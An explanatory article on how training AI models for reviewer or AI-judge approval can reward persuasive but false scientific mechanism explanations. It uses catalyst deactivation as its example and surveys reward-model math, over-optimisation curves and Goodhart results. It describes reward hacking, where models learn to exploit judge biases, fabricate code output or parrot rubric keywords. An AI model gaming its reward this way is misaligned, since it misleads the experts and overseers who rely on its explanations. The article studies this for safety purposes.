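# Persuasive but false mechanism explanations from AI models trained for reviewer approval

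## What a mechanism explanation is, and how approval becomes a training reward

A persuasive but false mechanism explanation is an account of how something works that convinces its reviewers but is wrong. Scientists have long produced such accounts, and AI models now do too when asked why a drug acts, why a reaction slows or why two particles leave different signals in a detector. AI models differ from scientists in how they are trained. Where no program can check an answer, developers commonly reward a model for answers that a person or another AI model judges to be good, and an explanation can be judged good without being true. Whether this training favours convincing but false explanations is an empirical question.

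### Mechanisms, descriptions and predictions

Philosophers of science have proposed many definitions of "mechanism" since the 1990s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal one that most of the field has adopted: a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions, suitably organised, are responsible for the phenomenon. The philosopher James Woodward further requires that a model of a mechanism show how the output would change if someone manipulated the parts. Combining these ideas gives a definition of a mechanism as the parts, processes and interactions that produce a phenomenon and determine how it responds to a change. A mechanism explanation is a prose account that names a mechanism as the cause of an observation.

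A catalyst speeds up a chemical reaction without being consumed by it. Many catalysts are tiny metal particles on a solid support, and the reaction happens at particular spots on the metal called active sites. Suppose a chemist runs such a reaction in a liquid, and product forms quickly in the first hour but slowly by the sixth. The chemist wants to know why the reaction slowed down.

Something may have covered the active sites. The metal may have come off the support and dissolved, which chemists call leaching. Or the catalyst may be fine and the reactant may be running low. (The real list is longer. The patent survey *Technology Trends of Catalysts in Hydrogenation Reactions* separates chemical blocking of the sites from physical blocking, and adds heat damage and mechanical damage to leaching.)

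"The rate halved between the first hour and the third" is a description, while "It will halve again by the fifth" is a prediction. Anyone who fits a curve to the data may get the prediction right without knowing the cause, just as a barometer reading predicts a storm without explaining it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) makes the same distinction for AI, because a system such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, does not necessarily form explanatory hypotheses or design the experiments that would decide between them. Some apparent explanations only restate the effect, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example that a powder causes hallucinations because of its hallucinogenic virtue. "The reaction slowed because the catalyst lost activity" is only slightly better, since it rules out a shortage of reactant but leaves everything else open.

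"By-products stuck to the catalyst's active sites, so fewer sites were available for the reaction" is a mechanism explanation. Anyone who gives it is predicting that cleaning the catalyst would restore its activity, and that prediction can be wrong.

### The observation that separates the candidates

All three causes produce a falling curve. They differ in how the reaction responds when the chemist does something to it.

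| Cause of the slowdown | Add fresh reactant | Clean the used catalyst | Test the liquid for metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked active sites | Rate stays well below its starting value | Rate recovers | Little metal |
| Loss of catalyst | Rate stays well below its starting value | Rate stays low | Metal present |
| Reactant running low | Rate recovers | Little effect | Little metal |

Real cases are messier than the table. Stroek and Albrecht (2022), in *Discovery of a simple iron catalyst reveals the intimate steps*, studied a dissolved iron catalyst whose reaction slowed with time, and slowed sooner when they started with more reactant. More reactant means more product, which suggested that the product was inhibiting the catalyst. But when they added extra product, the rate hardly changed. They then added fresh reactant to a run that was 70% complete, and only 11% of it converted in three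 hours, compared with 66% of the first batch in the same time, so a shortage of reactant couldn't explain the slowdown either. The remaining explanation was that the catalyst itself was decomposing, and a fragment of it appeared in their spectra. The product was still involved, since catalyst that they had heated with product before the run also performed badly, with 9% conversion in three hours. Before the first of these tests, a well-written paragraph claiming that the product simply blocked the catalyst would have fitted all the evidence.

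*Bromophosphatation as a Mode of Chiral Phosphoric Acid Catalyst Deactivation* uses a "same excess" experiment to test whether reactant depletion alone explains why a reaction slows. The chemists started a new run at the reactant concentrations that the original run had reached at 25% completion, but with fresh catalyst and no product. If depletion alone were responsible, the new curve would match the old one when shifted along the time axis by 0.8 hours, the time the original run took to reach 25% completion. Instead, the new run went faster, so something besides reactant depletion had slowed the original.

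The natural way to test whether a catalyst's active sites are blocked is to clean it. In *High Catalytic Performance of Mn-Doped Ce-Zr Catalysts for Chlorobenzene Elimination*, a catalyst's efficiency fell from 98% to about 80% over four runs. Heating it in air for twelve hours restored its efficiency to about 95%, while the same heating in nitrogen had almost no effect. The chemists suggest that oxygen had removed chlorine from the active sites. Chlorine's role is an inference, but heating in air would not have replaced metal lost from the catalyst, so leaching cannot account for most of the drop in efficiency.

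Leaching is harder to detect than the table implies. Neyyathala, Schunk and Hanf (2026), in *Leaching, redistribution, and dynamic heterogeneity in supported catalysts*, describe palladium catalysts that dissolve during the reaction, catalyze it in the liquid, and settle back on the support at the end. A chemist who tested the liquid only afterwards would find little metal and wrongly conclude that little had leached. They therefore ask for converging evidence from several kinds of test.

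A reviewer who is given only the rate curve and three paragraphs, one for each cause, can catch bad chemistry, bad arithmetic and claims that contradict the curve. But the reviewer cannot find out whether there is metal in the liquid, however carefully they read, because that requires testing the liquid. If a paragraph reports such a test, the reviewer has to take the report on trust. Philosophers call it underdetermination when several incompatible mechanisms fit the available data equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a "how-possibly" account, which describes how parts could produce a phenomenon, from a "how-actually" account, which describes how they do. It also points out that mechanistic accounts are intelligible partly because they have a narrative, in which each stage leads to the next until the outcome. A false how-possibly account can be just as intelligible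 in this way as a true account.

Proposing a sensible candidate and knowing how to test it are also partly separate skills in AI models. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) gave ten models 200 simulated catalytic reactions, each governed by one of 20 mechanisms, some of which included catalyst deactivation. Many of the mechanisms look alike in coarse measurements. A model could choose the starting concentrations for up to five experiments, and after each one it was told how well every candidate fitted the data so far. The weaker models often kept track of the leading candidates and could say how they differed, but they were less reliable at predicting what each candidate implied for a new experiment or choosing an experiment that would tell the candidates apart. AI models graded these skills. Chemists who checked a sample supported the scores for prediction and, less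 consistently, those for experiment design.

### How approval becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, the answer receives a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second model trained on human preferences.

Turning approval into a training reward begins with comparisons, in which the model writes two answers to one question and a reviewer picks the one they prefer. Suppose that in answer A the model confidently explains, step by step, how by-products covered the active sites. In answer B, it points out that the rate curve also fits two other causes and recommends testing the liquid for metal. A reviewer in a hurry may well pick A. Developers collect many such choices.

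They then fit a reward model to the choices. A reward model is a model, usually built from a language model, that predicts reviewers' preferences by giving each answer a score r. The standard formula turns a difference in scores into a probability:

P(reviewer prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two scores are equal, the reviewer is equally likely to pick either one. If A's score is higher by 1, the reviewer picks A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the reviewers' recorded choices as probable as possible. The truth about the reactor affects the scores only to the extent that it influenced those choices.

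Last, developers train the original model to score higher. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual objective, which is to maximise

average reward − β · KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

where KL measures how far the trained model's answers have drifted, in probability, from those of the starting model, and β sets the price of drifting. The penalty discourages answers that the starting model would almost never have written. It is no check on facts, since the starting model may already write fluent, mistaken chemistry.

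A newer variant replaces the fitted reward model with an AI judge, a language model that scores another model's output using a rubric, which is a weighted list of criteria. The judge marks the answer on each criterion, and the weighted total becomes the reward. For the catalyst question, a rubric might give points for naming a specific cause, connecting it to the rate data, considering an alternative and being clear. A false explanation can earn every point. A model can easily write "Other causes were considered and excluded", and Shan and Shao list parroting rubric keywords without the underlying reasoning as one way models exploit a rubric. Adding a criterion such as "attributes the slowdown to leaching" would make the reward depend on the truth, but writing it requires already knowing the answer, which nobody does for an open research question.

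### Why laboratories use such rewards

Developers use automatic checks where they can, such as running code against test cases or comparing a number with the correct one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes using simple rules and test cases to train on tasks that are easy to verify. Other tasks depend on a form of approval, with rubrics and an AI judge replacing the conventional reward model. The judge is the same model that is being trained. DeepSeek reports robust scoring with few human annotations. This method has a weakness for mechanism explanations, because a model's mistaken assumption about catalysts, for example, can affect both its explanation and the grade it gives.

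An explanation of why a reaction slows is hard to verify. Checking it takes a laboratory and perhaps several days, and reinforcement learning needs a large number of scores. Rubrics are cheaper, people can read their criteria, unlike a single opaque score, and training on them can improve results. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) cites the method Rubrics as Rewards, which reported relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, over baselines that used simple rating scales. The smaller gain is the better guide to correctness, because GPQA-Diamond has answer keys, while HealthBench is itself graded by rubric.

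Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the training for scientific explanation relies on approval. Shan and Shao find rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, and note that developers often document these practices only partly.

### True, plausible and faithful

People who worry about AI explanations may be worried about their truth, plausibility or faithfulness. An explanation is true if the mechanism it names is the one at work. It is plausible to the degree that a reviewer finds it likely before any decisive test. It is faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at its answer.

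*From Plausible to Actionable*, an opinion paper by Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), focuses mainly on plausibility and faithfulness, and shows that an explanation can have either one without the other. A model can report its reasoning accurately even when its answer is wrong, or offer a convincing rationale that had nothing to do with how it reached the answer. In the catalyst case, a model might name leaching as the cause only because the word appeared in the question, then justify that answer with a tidy argument about metal solubility. If the metal has leached, the explanation is true but unfaithful. Another model's explanation would be faithful but false if it inferred blocked sites from the shape of the curve and reported that inference, when the metal had in fact dissolved into the liquid.

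Plausibility also depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that technical vocabulary may impress a layperson where a doctor would spot the flawed reasoning. They cite Palta and colleagues and Fan and colleagues (both 2026), who found that people are often persuaded by a model's explanation of a wrong answer. Ajwani and colleagues (2025) named this effect "adversarial helpfulness".

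The subject here is the gap between an explanation's plausibility and its truth. Faithfulness concerns what happened inside the model. Even with a perfect record of that, the chemist would still need to test the liquid to find out whether the explanation is true.

### The four links

For approval-based training to end in experts believing false mechanisms, four things have to hold.

1. Reviewers respond to features other than truth, such as confidence, detail or a smooth causal story. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that vary those features and leave the truth of the explanation alone.
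2. The reward inherits the habit. A reward model fitted to reviewers' choices, or an AI judge with a rubric, gives extra credit for the same features.
3. Training strengthens those features. After training, the model's answers show more of them, and reviewers accept wrong answers more often than they did before.
4. Experts then accept false mechanisms. People who know the field, working with their normal time and tools, believe an explanation that a decisive test would refute.

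None of these links guarantees the next. Reviewers who like confident prose may like correct prose even more, in which case correct explanations would still generally earn higher rewards. A reward model's bias can also be too slight for training to amplify much. The fourth link is the most demanding, because an expert can ask for a sample of the liquid, while a reviewer has only the prose. Few if any studies follow the whole path from reward to mistaken expert, so the evidence for each link comes largely from separate experiments, often on tasks not closely related to chemistry.

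## Why selecting for approval can favour false explanations: the theoretical arguments

Reviewers who are right more than half the time can still train a model to write explanations that are mostly wrong. Whether they do depends on the kind of mistakes they make and on how strongly training selects for their approval. Even a reviewer who makes no mistakes may be unable to tell which mechanism is the real one, because several may fit everything the reviewer can see.

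### What goes into a judge's score

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write an AI judge's score for an answer as a sum of three terms:

score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias is the amount the judge adds to or subtracts from the score for features other than quality, such as length, a flattering tone or self-praise. The noise is random error unrelated to the answer. Wang and colleagues call it reward hacking when the average bias rises during training while the average true quality stays level or falls.

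A model cannot learn to attract noise, since nothing it writes makes a lucky mark more likely. It can learn to attract bias. To see when it will, suppose that training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(λ × score), where λ starts at zero and grows as training proceeds. (Training with the KL penalty would end exactly here if it worked perfectly, with λ = 1/β.) A little calculus gives the speed at which the two averages move as λ grows:

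change in average bias = Var(bias) + Cov(bias, quality)

change in average quality = Var(quality) + Cov(bias, quality)

The noise drops out. Var is the variance of a term across the answers the model currently gives. Cov, the covariance, is positive if the features the judge favours tend to occur in good answers, and negative if they tend to occur in bad ones.

Average quality therefore falls only if the covariance between quality and the features the judge favours is negative and larger in magnitude than the variance in quality. When a model's answers to a hard question are all about equally poor, that variance is small, so a slightly negative covariance is enough, and selection acts almost entirely on the judge's bias. The covariance can also change from positive to negative during training. For example, causal detail usually indicates that the writer knows the subject, but it stops being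 a reliable sign once the model starts to invent it.

The formulas also suggest that a model should start to exploit a judge's bias sooner in training if the feature the judge favours already tends to appear in good answers. Wang and colleagues added known biases to a judge in eight set-ups and saw this pattern in the six that led to reward hacking.

Their sum counts all of an answer's true quality towards the score, as though the judge could see all of it. A judge who has only the rate curve cannot tell whether metal has dissolved, so a leaching explanation scores no higher for being true. To represent this, the formula would need a negative bias that cancels the quality the explanation gains from being true.

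Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) show in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that systematically accepting wrong answers can do lasting damage, whereas random marking errors mainly slow training. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can check, and introduced known errors into the marking. When the marker accepted a random 20% of wrong answers, or rejected a random 50% of right ones, training took longer but reached about the same accuracy. When the marker instead accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model put that word in front of mostly correct arithmetic and then stopped improving. When the word was "python", the model wrote imitation computer code, made up the output, and ended with an accuracy near zero.

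The marker's error rate before training did not predict how much harm it did. Egashira and colleagues compared a marker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer with one that accepted them on one side only. The one-sided marker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but did more harm, apparently because it pushed the model consistently towards overestimates or underestimates. A developer who finds that reviewers make few errors on ordinary explanations may therefore know little about what training against those reviewers will produce.

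Random reviewer errors can also become systematic errors in the reward model. If a tired reviewer once picks the worse of two answers, a reward model fitted to that choice may score similar answers slightly too high every time they come up, and training can then teach the AI model to produce them.

### Over-optimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the standard measurement of what happens next. It compares the proxy reward, the score that training raises, with a more trusted reference score. Asking people to judge answers at every stage would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) instead. The large model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those choices. They then pushed a language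 model towards answers that the small reward models scored highly, and scored the results with the large one.

They pushed in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, involves no further training: the model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Writing d for the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, they found that the gain R in the reference score followed

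best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. In both formulas the reference score rises and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising for much longer. For best-of-n, the reference score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. Beyond that point, the optimised model scores lower than the original. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

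Ordinary noise in the reward model cannot produce the fall. If the proxy reward equals the reference score X plus independent, normally distributed noise Z, then each extra point of proxy reward brings, on average,

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

points of reference score. With equal variances, a point of proxy reward is worth half a point. That is disappointing but never harmful. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those on which they had fitted the reward model. If longer answers were better throughout the reward model's data, it may go on rewarding length in answers that have become far too long.

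A larger reward model delayed the decline. More comparisons also helped, though fewer than about 2,000 gave almost no benefit. A language model with 6 billion parameters over-optimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion. The KL penalty acted like early stopping, because it did not improve the reference score at any given distance from the starting model.

Later work has mostly extended the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. According to the summary in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with those methods over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter model.

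Developers can also collect fresh preferences and refit the reward model during training. If they split the same distance d into k rounds, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that refitting slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the last.

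How far a developer can safely push depends on how many comparisons stand behind the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a ceiling for an idealised case in which the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the permitted KL distance, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to the question. The ceiling exists because M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and we know nothing about the rest. The best of m random draws from a normal distribution improves very slowly with m, as √(2 log m). With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by about 37%. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), more optimisation gains nothing and risks exploiting the reward model's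 errors.

Aouad and colleagues then ran an experiment similar to Gao and colleagues', with a reference model of 70 billion parameters. For their smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak score. Log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, but a straight line in M explained only 57%. It is therefore more certain that the peak score grows slowly with M than that it follows a particular formula.

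The reference score in all these curves is itself a measure of approval, which greatly limits what they show about false explanations. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out mistakes in the preferences themselves, as when people choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. Their example is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. The curves show how a model can lose its reviewers' real approval when it is trained to maximise a prediction of that approval, but a persuasive false explanation keeps the real approval. A developer could therefore stop training exactly at the peak and still have a model that writes such explanations. Fresh preferences from the same reviewers would not help, because they would make the reward model better at predicting what the reviewers approve of, including any false chemistry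 the reviewers believe.

### A higher threshold can let through fewer true explanations

Invented numbers can illustrate how selection affects the reviewers' own mistakes. Suppose that one in five candidate explanations is true, and that reviewers score each one for appeal. The scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for true explanations, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 for false ones. False explanations vary more because facts constrain them less. They don't have to fit the awkward details, so how clumsy or elegant they are depends on the writer.

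Reviewers approve every explanation that scores above a threshold. With the threshold at 1, half of the true explanations pass, which is 10% of all candidates. About 25% of the false ones also pass, which is 20% of all candidates. So 10 out of every 30 approved explanations are true, or about 33%.

If the threshold rises to 4, a true explanation must score three standard deviations above the average for true explanations to pass, and only 0.13% do. A false one must score only 2.67 standard deviations above the average for false explanations, and 0.38% do. Since false candidates were four times as common to begin with, true explanations fall to 8% of those that pass.

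| Approval threshold | True share if false explanations vary more (standard deviation 1.5) | True share if both kinds vary equally (standard deviation 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 44% |
| 2 | 30% | 64% |
| 3 | 20% | 81% |
| 4 | 8% | 91% |

The reviewers in the middle column find true explanations more appealing on average, so a lenient threshold selects true explanations more often than picking at random. At a threshold of 3, however, their approval carries no information about whether an explanation is true, and above 3 it is evidence that the explanation is false. Only about one candidate in 300 scores above 4, so a person reading explanations one at a time would rarely see one. A model that picks the best of several hundred drafts, or that has trained at length for approval, will produce them routinely.

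With equal spreads, the same rise in the threshold increases the share of true explanations from 44% to 91%. If true explanations have the wider spread, perhaps because only a true account can connect many independent facts, more than 99% of explanations above a threshold of 4 are true.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved general results of this kind in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They model the score as true quality plus an error and ask what happens to the average quality of accepted answers as the threshold rises without limit. If the error is independent of quality and has a heavy tail, meaning extreme values are fairly common, the average quality of accepted answers falls back to the average for all answers, because the highest scores come almost entirely from huge errors.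 If the error is independent and has a light enough tail, as with a normal distribution, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of accepted answers rises without limit.

A KL penalty doesn't protect against this either when the scoring errors are heavy-tailed. A model can greatly raise its average score by giving a few extremely overrated answers slightly more often, which barely moves it from its starting point.

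Kwa and colleagues examined two publicly available reward models and found mostly light tails. If errors were independent of quality, light tails should have kept the reference score from falling, but Gao and colleagues had seen it fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that errors and quality are not independent. They are also not independent in the table's middle column, where errors are larger for false explanations than for true ones.

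They give a striking example of what dependence can do. Quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge scores very good and very bad answers perfectly, but makes large random errors on middling ones, those between −1 and 1. The score is right on average at every level of quality. Yet as the threshold rises, nearly all the accepted answers turn out to be middling ones that got lucky. (Kwa and colleagues give their average quality in the limit as 0. It is actually 1, the top of the middling range, because better answers need less luck, but the conclusion survives: quality stops improving however high the threshold goes.)

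Capping scores, as a rubric with full marks does, rules out the heavy-tailed disaster. But once most answers get full marks, the judge's scores no longer distinguish true answers from false ones, and training stalls much as it did with the password "Certainly".

So the mathematics allows approval to be either an excellent filter or a terrible one. How good it is depends on how often the most appealing explanations are false, and that has to be measured.

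### One answer where several mechanisms fit

The arguments so far depend on reviewers making errors, but McCormick (2026), in *Position*, makes one that applies even to perfect reviewers. Scientists usually observe only a mechanism's traces, and several mechanisms can leave the same traces, a problem known as underdetermination. McCormick calls a question about the mechanism "identified" if its answer is the same for every mechanism that fits the evidence and the stated assumptions.

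Two of McCormick's propositions show that better measurement of the same traces may not be enough to tell competing explanations apart. For example, an instrument reading may depend on a hidden quantity, such as the amount of by-product on a catalyst. The same readings could come from that amount through one calibration curve, or from its logarithm through another. The two accounts fit equally well but imply different effects of doubling the amount. Proposition 1 shows that this kind of ambiguity exists even when each set of readings depends on a single hidden quantity and contains no error. Proposition 2 shows that it remains when the readings are noisy.

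Proposition 3 is about giving a single answer. Suppose that two mechanisms, M₁ and M₂, would produce exactly the same pattern of data, but that the answer to some question is a₁ under M₁ and a₂ under M₂. Then for any rule that turns the data into one answer,

worst-case probability of a wrong answer ≥ 1/2

Since the data look the same under both mechanisms, the rule has the same probability p₁ of answering a₁ under either mechanism, and the same probability p₂ of answering a₂. It cannot give both answers at once, so p₁ + p₂ is at most 1. The rule is wrong with probability 1 − p₁ under M₁ and 1 − p₂ under M₂. These two probabilities add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

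The same reasoning with three incompatible answers gives a bound of 2/3. This applies to a chemist who has only the curve and cannot tell whether the cause is blocked sites, lost metal or a shortage of reactant. McCormick adds the corollary that more data of the same kind do not change the bound. For example, recording the rate every minute instead of every hour gives a smoother curve, but all three causes still fit it.

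The bound still applies when answers are selected for approval by a reviewer who sees only the same data. The model proposes answers and the reviewer picks one, so together they form a rule that turns the data into a single answer. Adding more reviewers who see the same data does not change this. The argument does not cover a reviewer who runs a test or knows something that rules out one mechanism.

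The proposition concerns only the worst case, so it does not imply that half of all mechanism explanations are wrong. If leaching caused nine out of ten slowdowns in a certain type of reactor, a model that always gave leaching as the cause would be right 90% of the time. In the other 10% of cases, its explanation would be false but just as well written.

McCormick calls the resulting danger "narrative collapse", in which a set of mechanisms that fit the evidence shrinks to one story, and readers naturally take that story to be better supported than it is. A list of causes can have the same fault if it does not make clear which causes exclude each other and what evidence would distinguish them. Scientists have always done this too, but McCormick argues that language models do it quickly and at scale, and that in a long conversation they may keep elaborating a mechanism they adopted early on.

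Experiments are needed to show how often models do this, as McCormick accepts. *HypoSpace* (2025) offers some evidence. It asks models to propose hypotheses that fit the data, on problems where a program can list every hypothesis that does. It measures how many of a model's proposals are valid, how many are distinct, and how much of the full list they cover. The models tended to keep proposing hypotheses from a small part of the list, including on real genetic data that more than 100 hypotheses fitted. This result concerns what models can produce when asked for alternatives, and it does not show whether selection for approval contributed to it. Selection for approval would make narrative collapse worse if reviewers preferred a firm answer, but would tend to reduce it if they gave credit for alternatives that also fit the data.

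People can believe in a false mechanism for a long time on this kind of evidence. McCormick gives the example of the theory that "bad air" caused epidemics. Foul smells, stagnant water and sewage did predict disease, and the sanitary reforms that the theory inspired often improved health. These facts also fitted the germ theory. Scientists could distinguish the two theories only with new kinds of evidence, such as comparisons between water sources and the isolation of microbes in the laboratory.

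McCormick also ran a simulation based on Gregor Mendel's pea plants. Mendel crossed plants that had round yellow seeds with plants that had wrinkled green ones. All the offspring had round yellow seeds, and when Mendel crossed those offspring with each other, the four combinations of shape and colour appeared in the ratio 9:3:3:1. Mendel proposed that each plant carries pairs of hereditary factors, that one factor in a pair can mask the other, and that shape and colour are inherited independently. McCormick compared this with an explanation that doesn't involve heredity, in which shape and colour are decided by separate weighted coin flips, each giving the dominant trait three times out of four. This also yields exactly 9:3:3:1, so nobody could distinguish the two explanations by counting these plants, however many there were.

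Mendel's rule and the coin flips give different predictions for other crosses. If one of the round yellow offspring is crossed with a wrinkled green plant, Mendel's rule gives each of the four combinations a probability of 25%, while the coin flips still give 9:3:3:1. McCormick trained 60 small neural networks to predict offspring from the parents' appearance, using only the original kind of cross, and tested them on this new one. McCormick trained another 60 on four kinds of cross, with a label for each kind, and then measured each network's distance from its group's average by adding up the differences in the four probabilities. Among the networks that predicted almost as well as the best in their group, the mean distance was 0.095 without the labelled crosses and 0.029 with them.

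The comparison is biased towards McCormick's conclusion, because the labelled data included the cross that the question was about, while the other networks had never seen a wrinkled green parent. The result is better evidence that the right experiment answers the question than that labels do.

Without the labelled crosses, the networks also largely agreed on a wrong answer, a less noticeable result that may be more worrying. On average, they gave round yellow offspring a probability of nearly a half, instead of a quarter. On the same scale as before, their average was therefore at least about 0.4 from the right answer, about four times their typical distance from each other. A reviewer who takes agreement between several models as a sign of truth could likewise accept a wrong answer.

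### Is the best explanation the likeliest one?

Selecting for approval has a reasonable defence. Scientists regularly choose between theories that fit the same data, partly by asking which explains the data best. If good explanations tend to be true, reviewers who reward them are rewarding truth, at least on average.

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning inference to the best explanation. Its best-known defender, Lipton (2000), notes in *Inference to the Best Explanation* that logic alone only occasionally settles whether evidence supports a theory, as when an observation strictly contradicts a hypothesis and so refutes it. Lipton proposes that in other cases scientists use how well a theory explains the evidence as a guide.

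The "best" explanation here might mean the likeliest, which is the one the evidence supports most strongly, or the loveliest, which is the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. Explaining a powder's effects by its "hallucinogenic virtue" is very likely to be right but not at all lovely. Conspiracy theories are often unlikely but lovely, since they would explain a great deal if they were true. Advising scientists to infer the likeliest explanation would not help them, because they want to know how to find it. The lecture notes *Inference to the Best Explanation* quote Lipton comparing such advice to saying that great chefs cook the tastiest meals. *Inference to the best explanation and the new size elitism* (Elliott, 2021) quotes a more interesting claim from Lipton's later work, that the loveliest explanation is also the likeliest.

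A reviewer can judge from the prose alone how much an explanation would illuminate if it were true, which Lipton calls its loveliness, but not whether it is true. Training on approval is therefore likely to select for loveliness, which helps find true explanations only if Lipton is right that lovelier explanations are more likely to be true.

*Against Inference to the Best Explanation* describes a dispute over whether a theory's success in explaining something is a reason to think the theory more probable. Lipton took seriously the worry that a lovely explanation might describe a nicer world than the actual one. He named this worry after Voltaire, who mocked the idea that ours is the best of all possible worlds.

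Training also weakens whatever connection there is between loveliness and truth. When scientists propose explanations in order to find out what happened, loveliness may well be a sign of truth. But a model trained for approval has had an incentive to produce loveliness by any means available, so loveliness may stop being a sign of truth, just as length stops being a sign of a good answer once it is rewarded.

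A different objection, from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, is that inference to the best explanation picks only from the explanations someone has thought of, all of which may be false. The chosen explanation is then only the best of a "bad lot". With Stroek and Albrecht's iron catalyst, a reviewer choosing between inhibition by the product and a shortage of reactant would have been choosing between two false explanations.

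*Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* sets out three replies, two of them Lipton's. One is that scientists can turn a comparison between rivals into a verdict on a single theory, for instance by comparing the theory with its denial, since one of the two must be true. This is logically sound but gives a reviewer little help. "The metal did not leach" covers every other cause, including those nobody has thought of, so no one can rate how well it explains the curve.

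Lipton also replies that van Fraassen's position is incoherent, because anyone who can reliably pick the best explanation in a set must already know a lot about the subject, and so would tend to have included the true explanation among the candidates. This argument has some force when an experienced chemist draws up the list. It is much weaker when a model produces the candidates and a reviewer ranks them partly by how well they read, because judging how well an explanation reads does not require knowing what happens in reactors.

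The philosopher Jonah Schupbach replies that van Fraassen wrongly faults inference to the best explanation for the quality of the candidate explanations it is given. A form of reasoning can be sound even when its inputs are poor, just as a valid argument can have false premises. This may well save inference to the best explanation as a form of reasoning, but it is less reassuring in practice, because here the candidate explanations come from a model whose training rewarded approval.

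Simplicity is the part of loveliness with the strongest claim to be a guide to truth, and psychologists have separately studied people's preference for it in experiments. A simple mechanism has few parts to adjust, so it is compatible with few patterns of data. If the data match one of those patterns, that counts in its favour, whereas a mechanism with twenty adjustable parts could have matched almost anything. This is a good argument against needlessly complicated explanations, but it does not help to choose between two simple mechanisms that both predict exactly what happened.

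The peas are such a case, and it is not even clear which account is simpler. McCormick describes the coin flips as a deliberately simple alternative. The coin-flip account needs two numbers and no hidden factors, so a reviewer who judged simplicity by counting parts would wrongly choose it. Another reviewer might find Mendel's account simpler because the three-to-one ratio follows from it, while the coin-flip account has to assume the ratio.

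McCormick responds to the defence that simplicity often works, but that choosing an explanation because it is simple relies on an assumption about the world. McCormick argues that scientists should state this assumption, the alternatives it excludes, and a test that could prove it wrong. Reviewers who score explanations for training state none of these. If they prefer simple mechanisms, the reward model learns to score such mechanisms higher, and the trained model will favour them even in fields such as biology, where the true mechanisms are often complicated.

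## What makes people find an explanation convincing: psychological experiments

Suppose that the metal in the chemist's reactor has dissolved, and that an AI model wrongly blames something else:

> By-products blocked the catalyst's active sites. This one cause explains the falling rate, the lower yield and the leftover reactant. As by-products built up, they stuck to the metal, leaving fewer sites free and slowing the reaction. The sites are like parking spaces filling up with cars that never leave. At the electronic level, the by-products' orbitals overlap with those of the metal.

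An explanation can appeal to people because it names a single cause, covers several observations, tells a story, offers an analogy or adds detail from a lower-level science. Psychologists have studied most of these features. In a typical experiment, they vary one feature and ask people how satisfying or how probable the explanation is.

The participants are mostly students or online workers with no special knowledge of the subject. People, not AI models, wrote the explanations, most of which are only a few sentences long. The experiments don't involve reward models or training, so they can show only that people respond to features of an explanation other than its truth. This is the first step in how training for reviewer approval could mislead experts.

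### One cause or several

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to diagnose an alien with two symptoms. The alien could have one disease that causes both symptoms, or two diseases that each cause one. When students knew nothing about how common the diseases were, 96% preferred the single disease.

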